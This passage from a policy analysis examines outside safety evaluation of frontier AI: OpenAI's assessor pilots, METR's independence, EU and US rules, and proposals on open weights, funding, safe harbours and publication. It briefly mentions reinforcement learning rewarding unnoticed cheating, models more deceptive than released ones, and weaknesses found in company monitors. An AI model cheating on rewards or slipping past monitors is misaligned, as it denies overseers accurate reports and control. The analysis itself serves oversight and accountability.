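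Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This arrangement is weaker than the presumption in favour of access that Charnock and colleagues recommend, but it gives OpenAI more reason to avoid refusing than if refusals stayed private.

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce staff member involved and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI and can then take the matter to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise concerns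 with the committee directly.

Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can't publish any results about such models, which undercuts the main reason for working inside the company. If it found that the internal model was much more deceptive than the released ones, the public report could not include that finding. The board committee would see it in the unredacted report, but OpenAI and its board would decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

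Transluce describes the exercise as a first step and warns that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. It plans to use its final report to document how its working conditions compare with AEF-1. The two sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's assignment at OpenAI is narrower than its arrangement with Anthropic, but it examines one part of OpenAI's work in depth. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and it can also reward cheating that nobody notices. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that the company's tests and monitors missed. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within that run and the agreed resources, and will decide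 which experiments to repeat or refine. OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR for another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, following the one in October. METR's standing policy is to take no payment for such assessments.

Goodfire's role is different because its main audience, according to OpenAI, is the company's own researchers, who will use its work to find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right even though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that mainly helps a developer debug its training isn't in a good position to assess the result independently. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is true, Goodfire has shown some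 willingness to remain separate.

### What the pilots leave out

Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but found that the programme does not deliver employee-level access. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought this was probably a retreat from the pledge, but hoped the pilots would lead to something closer to it.

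In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessments are very narrow in scope and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

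Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees the assessors can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. It also said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims in question.

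This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about scope, because an evaluator checking whether training encouraged subversion needs checkpoints and training records more than general access to every system. It answers the complaint about employees poorly. A worried employee who isn't on the list may not want to approach an assessor who must first tell the company, and a procedure for requesting interviews doesn't help an assessor who doesn't know whom to request.

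The lack of Slack access has a similar effect, because messages can show what staff were worried about before the company made the decisions recorded in its formal documents. OpenAI has some reason to restrict access, since Slack also contains much that is unrelated to safety. An obvious compromise would be to give assessors access to the channels used by the teams they are examining.

### How independent is METR?

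Gyges's objections go further, because they would apply even if a company gave evaluators everything they asked for. On September 16, before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and too dependent on the company's goodwill to act as a check on it.

METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also worked from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet accountants' standards of independence. Anthropic's own test is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally, which doesn't rule out close friendships with the people whose work they judge.

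The usual remedies for conflicts of interest are disclosure, rules about who can work on which assessment, and cooling-off periods before someone moves between an evaluator and a developer. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure and a cooling-off period. Such rules can address job offers and shareholdings, but they work less well in a field where most of the qualified people know one another. Evaluators from government, or from several organisations with different backgrounds, would help more.

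Gyges makes two financial arguments. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. The credits from the Hugging Face investigation show how much this free use can be worth. But METR used them to analyse OpenAI's data, so they are better understood as a cost of the investigation than as income. They create a different kind of dependence, since METR couldn't do such work if the companies stopped providing them.

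The other argument is about METR's funding. Gyges points out that METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up with METR but acknowledges having no proof. The connection is worth disclosing, but it is weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic can influence METR. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, so the RAND grant is a limited part of its funding.

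That money may also help with staffing. According to Gyges, METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands. The cases above suggest that small teams can answer specific questions. One person found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors, and three people reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack, though those three had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Six people can't watch everything that happens at Anthropic, so they need to choose carefully which questions to investigate.

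Gyges considered the lack of legal authority the least important objection, but it may be the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is therefore accurate about where the evaluators work and what they can see, but not about their power to act on what they find.

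In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. METR thereby answers the charge that it misrepresents its role, but concedes Gyges's main point. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports helps somewhat, because METR could publish an unfavourable conclusion before losing its access. A company that expelled its evaluators right after such a report would also have to explain why.

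Evaluators who keep their access can feel this pressure too. In its Hugging Face report, METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Few evaluators have been so frank, and the admission is stronger evidence of dependence than anything in Gyges's account of grants and friendships. Someone who tests a downloaded model has much less reason to make such compromises.

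### From pledge to report

Amodei's pledge came in September, no later than Altman's response on September 12. The table estimates how long each company took from there.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Between September 1 and 12, 2026 | September 12, 2026 |
| Arrangement announced | October 15 | November 16 |
| Delay from pledge | 33 to 44 days | 65 days |
| First access with a published date | By October 15 | Early December (Transluce), about 80 days after the pledge |
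| First report under the arrangement | November 5, 54 to 65 days after the pledge | Probably mid-January 2027 or later, at least four months after the pledge |

In the Anthropic figures, the November 5 assessments count as the first results of the new access. METR's October 20 review came out sooner but continued a series that began a year earlier. The OpenAI estimate depends on Transluce finishing its six weeks before publishing. Apollo's four months would probably end in the spring, but it plans two reports and could publish one earlier.

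These delays are longer than most of the access windows that evaluators had before earlier releases, and they result more from negotiation than from technical difficulty. Both companies already knew METR. OpenAI had it testing internal monitors that same autumn, and METR published the results on October 22, 40 days after Altman's pledge. OpenAI had moved even faster in July, when investigators from METR and Redwood arrived 16 days after the end of the period they were examining.

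## Legal and policy texts: what the rules ask of each route

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access voluntarily and largely on terms the companies set. Governments have started to write rules on outside evaluation, and the European Union has gone furthest, but most of these rules are voluntary or let the developer choose the evaluator.

### The EU's law and its code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. They normally apply to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model of this size. But the Act lets developers do the testing themselves.

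The duty to bring in outsiders comes from a companion document to the Act, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025). Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on July 10. Signing is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the matching parts of the Act. Other companies have to prove compliance another way.

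Signatories of the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access evaluators should get, which can include activations, gradients, word probabilities, the chain of thought, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Because this is an example and not a minimum, a three-day window doesn't automatically violate the Code. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al.) points out that the Code also doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, and proposes the levels AL1 to AL3 to address this.

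Signatories can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as another model that has already been through the Code's process. To show this, a company needs detailed information about the other model, which it usually has only for its own models and possibly for open-weight ones. A company that publishes its weights could therefore help another company avoid an outside evaluation. The second case is when a company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

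After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They must also publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. Under the Code, signatories can give access through an API, a visit to the company, hardware that the company supplies, or weights published for download. An open-weight release can therefore count as access after release, but it doesn't replace the evaluation before release.

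Civil society groups are eligible in principle, but most don't qualify in practice because evaluators who test before release need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. What counts as qualified and independent is still under discussion, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about it. The Code also concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers should look for other large-scale risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a group that studies biased hiring tools, for example, would have to persuade them that its subject counts as one.

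The Code's treatment of open weights also matters less because several major publishers of open-weight models, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed it as of January 2026. OpenAI and Mistral had signed by then.

The Commission's own powers apply whether or not a developer has signed anything. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could start making such demands on August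 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. These powers are the closest EU law comes to those of a bank examiner, but they give outside evaluators no right of access unless the Commission appoints them.

### American laws, orders and promises

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is binding but requires disclosure, not access. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework that includes their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A company could comply by reporting that none did. The law does remove one possible obstacle to early testing. Giving a model to someone mainly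 for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so it doesn't trigger the duties that come with deployment.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a licensing system in practice, since the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. The early access goes to the government, not to independent evaluators.

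CAISI gets access to closed models through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It can test open-weight models without an agreement, as it did with Kimi K2 Thinking.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. If OpenAI's four pilots satisfy the Accord, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible, a company can keep its pledge with quite narrow assessments.

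The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment and to hand over material such as code and weights on request. As in the executive order, the government would be the main evaluator.

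| Rule | Binding? | Who gets access | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Commission's powers | Yes | AI Office and experts it appoints | Only as appointed experts |
| EU Code, before release | Voluntary to sign | Qualified evaluators | Eligible, but conditions are demanding |
| EU Code, after release | Voluntary to sign | Evaluators the company selects, or everyone if it publishes the weights | Eligible |
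| SB 53 | Yes | Nobody | Can read the disclosures |
| June 2026 executive order | No | Federal government | No guaranteed role |
| CAISI agreements | No | CAISI | No guaranteed role |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors or evaluators who partner with the companies | No guaranteed role |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Not law | Department of Energy | No guaranteed role |

Other countries mostly rely on developers to assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. The rules providing for independent review tend to come from financial supervision and data protection. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, central bank guidance calls for qualified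 outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. Such a review could protect a bank's customers without revealing much about the underlying model.

### Standards written by evaluators

Evaluators have tried to fill some of these gaps themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network whose founding members also include METR and SecureBio. On December 4, 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish. The standard is voluntary, but according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions.

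AEF-1 is a way to judge an evaluation, so it can't help a group that has been unable to start one. Adan and colleagues note that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator with sufficient access.

Its rules on conflicts of interest have drawn sharper criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist covers evaluation staff who simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who left such a job last month or are considering an offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist entry was still "No" because it covers only simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR didn't conceal the talks.

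Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Forum could fix both problems by rewriting a few questions. Evaluators' hope of being invited back will be harder to address, because disclosing it doesn't remove it.

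The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18, concerns evaluators who work inside companies. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a civil society group. They call for:

- evaluators who are independent of the company, keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings
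- several organisations with different expertise, who can publicly explain where they disagree
- openness about the methods, the findings, the access and the terms
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff

OpenAI's pilots don't meet the last condition because they use lists of approved employees. The letter limits redaction more strictly than most agreements so far. It would let a company remove material only through a time-limited process and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

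The exception for intellectual property could still cover a lot. Anthropic could probably have used it to justify the redactions in METR's November assessment. The letter also asks companies to give independent researchers broader access, but it doesn't mention open weights.

### One proposal for closed models and one for open ones

*Frontier AI Auditing* covers only closed-weight models, from companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. It excludes open-weight models because its methods are meant to get around access problems that often don't arise with them, and because the safeguards and procedures to be audited are quite different.

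Its main tool is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper equates this with the best current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all leading developers. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change, for instance when the company updates the model.

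Leaving out open-weight models simplifies the framework but creates a gap. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, which puts them within the paper's one-year limit on that measure. Their developers also have staff, security systems and internal uses of AI that outsiders can't examine by downloading a model, so an auditor would have as much reason to examine Moonshot's procedures as OpenAI's.

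Tse and colleagues want most of the evaluation work done before the developer publishes the weights. They say auditors should get full access to the weights and internal states, because attackers will have the same access after release. The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A green model can go straight to open release. A yellow model needs restricted or staged release, which might mean access for vetted researchers first, then an API, then the weights. The developer suspends the release of a red model. Tse and colleagues say the thresholds should be lower than for closed models, because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards.

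This would give outsiders time with the model while the developer can still change its mind, which most open-weight releases do not. However, the developer decides which zone its model belongs in, and no regulator checks the decision. The framework also deliberately leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. That may be true of the published model, but a developer can lose control of a model during training or internal use, whether or not it later releases the weights.

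The proposals would work better together, because *Frontier AI Auditing* covers the examination of the company while Tse and colleagues address the timing. Neither would prevent a regulator from requiring an open-weight developer to undergo a company-wide audit and release its most dangerous models in stages.

### Counting published weights as compliance

The EU's Code accepts published weights as a way to give evaluators access after release, and there is a good case for other rules to do the same. A download allows deeper study of the model than any public API. The developer can't select friendly evaluators or cut off critical ones, and civil society groups get the same files as government institutes.

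But a company could publish its weights, claim that this meets its obligation, and leave the evaluation to anyone who chooses to do it. The Code provides for evaluators to have free access, and a free download does not quite give them that when the model is expensive to run.

A more general problem with counting access, which applies equally to closed models, is that access does not itself provide evidence. Brookings, an American research institute, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026, after leading companies had promised evaluators access to their operations. The article discusses how to make the results useful. *AuditBench* supports the distinction between access and evidence, since its AI agent sometimes misread what a white-box tool had found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may also achieve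 little if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

A rule could meet these objections by counting published weights towards access after release and requiring separate evidence of testing. The developer would have to point to a competent outside evaluation, with its methods and results, or pay for one. Publishing weights should not count towards testing before release, because outsiders get the weights only at release.

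### Stricter testing before an irreversible release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a testing error is more serious than with a hosted model. Evaluators also have to test what the model can do after tampering, which takes longer.

Opponents can reply that a new model should be compared with those already available. If an equally capable model is free to download, holding back another one for a month prevents little harm. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning but note that each release may add only a small risk compared with the one before, while the total rises to a level that nobody would have accepted in one step.

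A stricter rule could also lead some developers to keep their models closed, and outside researchers would lose the white-box access they now have. Other developers might publish from a country that doesn't apply the rule. The EU can set conditions for models that companies offer on its market, but it can't stop someone from copying a file that is already online.

The sensible compromise is to make testing depend on the model's ability. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit for open models that would surpass the best closed ones, standard evaluations for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well behind. For models near the top, a regulator could require developers to host the model for at least 20 business days before releasing the weights, during which a few outside teams could fine-tune it. Kimi K3 was hosted for about seven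 business days, so this rule would have nearly tripled the wait, which seems a modest delay before a release that can't be reversed.

### Public funding for computing power

Public funding would help most with open-weight models, because evaluators themselves usually have to pay for the machines. For four weeks of work with K3, the machines cost about $36,000.

Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, looking separately at who designed the tests and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. Evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others for infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence, so control of the resources matters as well as their quantity. Adan and colleagues regard a grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, while a provider can withdraw its free credits. By that reasoning, money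 that evaluators can spend on any machine is better than cloud credits donated by a company they may want to test.

There are several proposals for funding outside evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer choose their own. It assumes that safety claims for AI rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is too strong, since Agarwal and several government institutes have tested open-weight models without being chosen by the developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses Germany's TÜV organisations, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as its model. California has begun planning a public computing cluster under SB 53, though not specifically for audits.

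The money might not go where it is most needed, since some evaluators may need engineers more than processors. A public fund also becomes a gatekeeper. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A fund that accredited only specialists in catastrophic risk would repeat the pattern of today's negotiated access.

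Taxpayers may also wonder why they should pay to test the products of very rich companies. A levy on large developers, with an independent body deciding how to spend it, would address that concern. Funding also needs to be fast, because a grant committee that meets twice a year can't help anyone test a model in the week it comes out.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

A safe harbour would protect testers from suspensions and lawsuits if they followed certain rules. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, a workshop account from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes calls for this kind of legal protection.

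The EU's Code contains a version of this protection. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to after release. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. This helps selected evaluators, but it doesn't clearly protect an ordinary customer who tests a model without being selected, such as Agarwal, whose key OpenAI revoked.

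Testers are hard to tell from attackers, because both may ask a model for help with a pathogen and a criminal could claim to be doing research. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends targeted safe harbours that depend on auditors' compliance with established best practices. This condition would reassure companies, but best practices tend to come from established organisations, and a small group might not know them or be able to afford to follow them. A better test would be whether people limit the harm, report serious flaws privately first and keep records of their work.

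A safe harbour would matter less for open weights, because the developer can't switch off a downloaded copy. It would still help protect people from licence terms or legal threats that discourage them from publishing, and it should also cover inference providers' customers. A developer's promise can't override criminal law, so only legislation could fully protect people who run the most dangerous tests, such as fine-tuning a model to help with biological weapons.

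### A guaranteed right to publish

Testers of downloaded models can already publish without the developer's approval, so guaranteeing that right would mainly help evaluators with negotiated access. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default and share enough for others to judge the work and, where feasible, repeat it. Most contracts with developers instead make confidentiality the default and allow exceptions.

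The EU's Code limits how long a signatory can hold up publication by evaluators who get access after release. The signatory can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Thirty business days is a reasonable time to fix a fault, but the limit applies to tests of models already on the market, and the most contested findings concern unreleased models and companies' internal work.

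Developers have two serious arguments against extending such a guarantee. First, some findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a working method for bypassing safeguards against biological weapons. Second, as long as access is voluntary, a company that can't control the report may decide not to give evaluators access at all. The second argument would be much weaker if the law required access, because companies could no longer refuse.

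A workable rule would always let evaluators publish their overall judgement, the access they had, and a description of what the company removed. The company could withhold specific passages for a limited time if it stated its reasons. A regulator would receive the complete report and could overrule excessive redactions. METR's contract with Anthropic already gives it some of these rights, but METR has no regulator to appeal to when it disagrees with a redaction.
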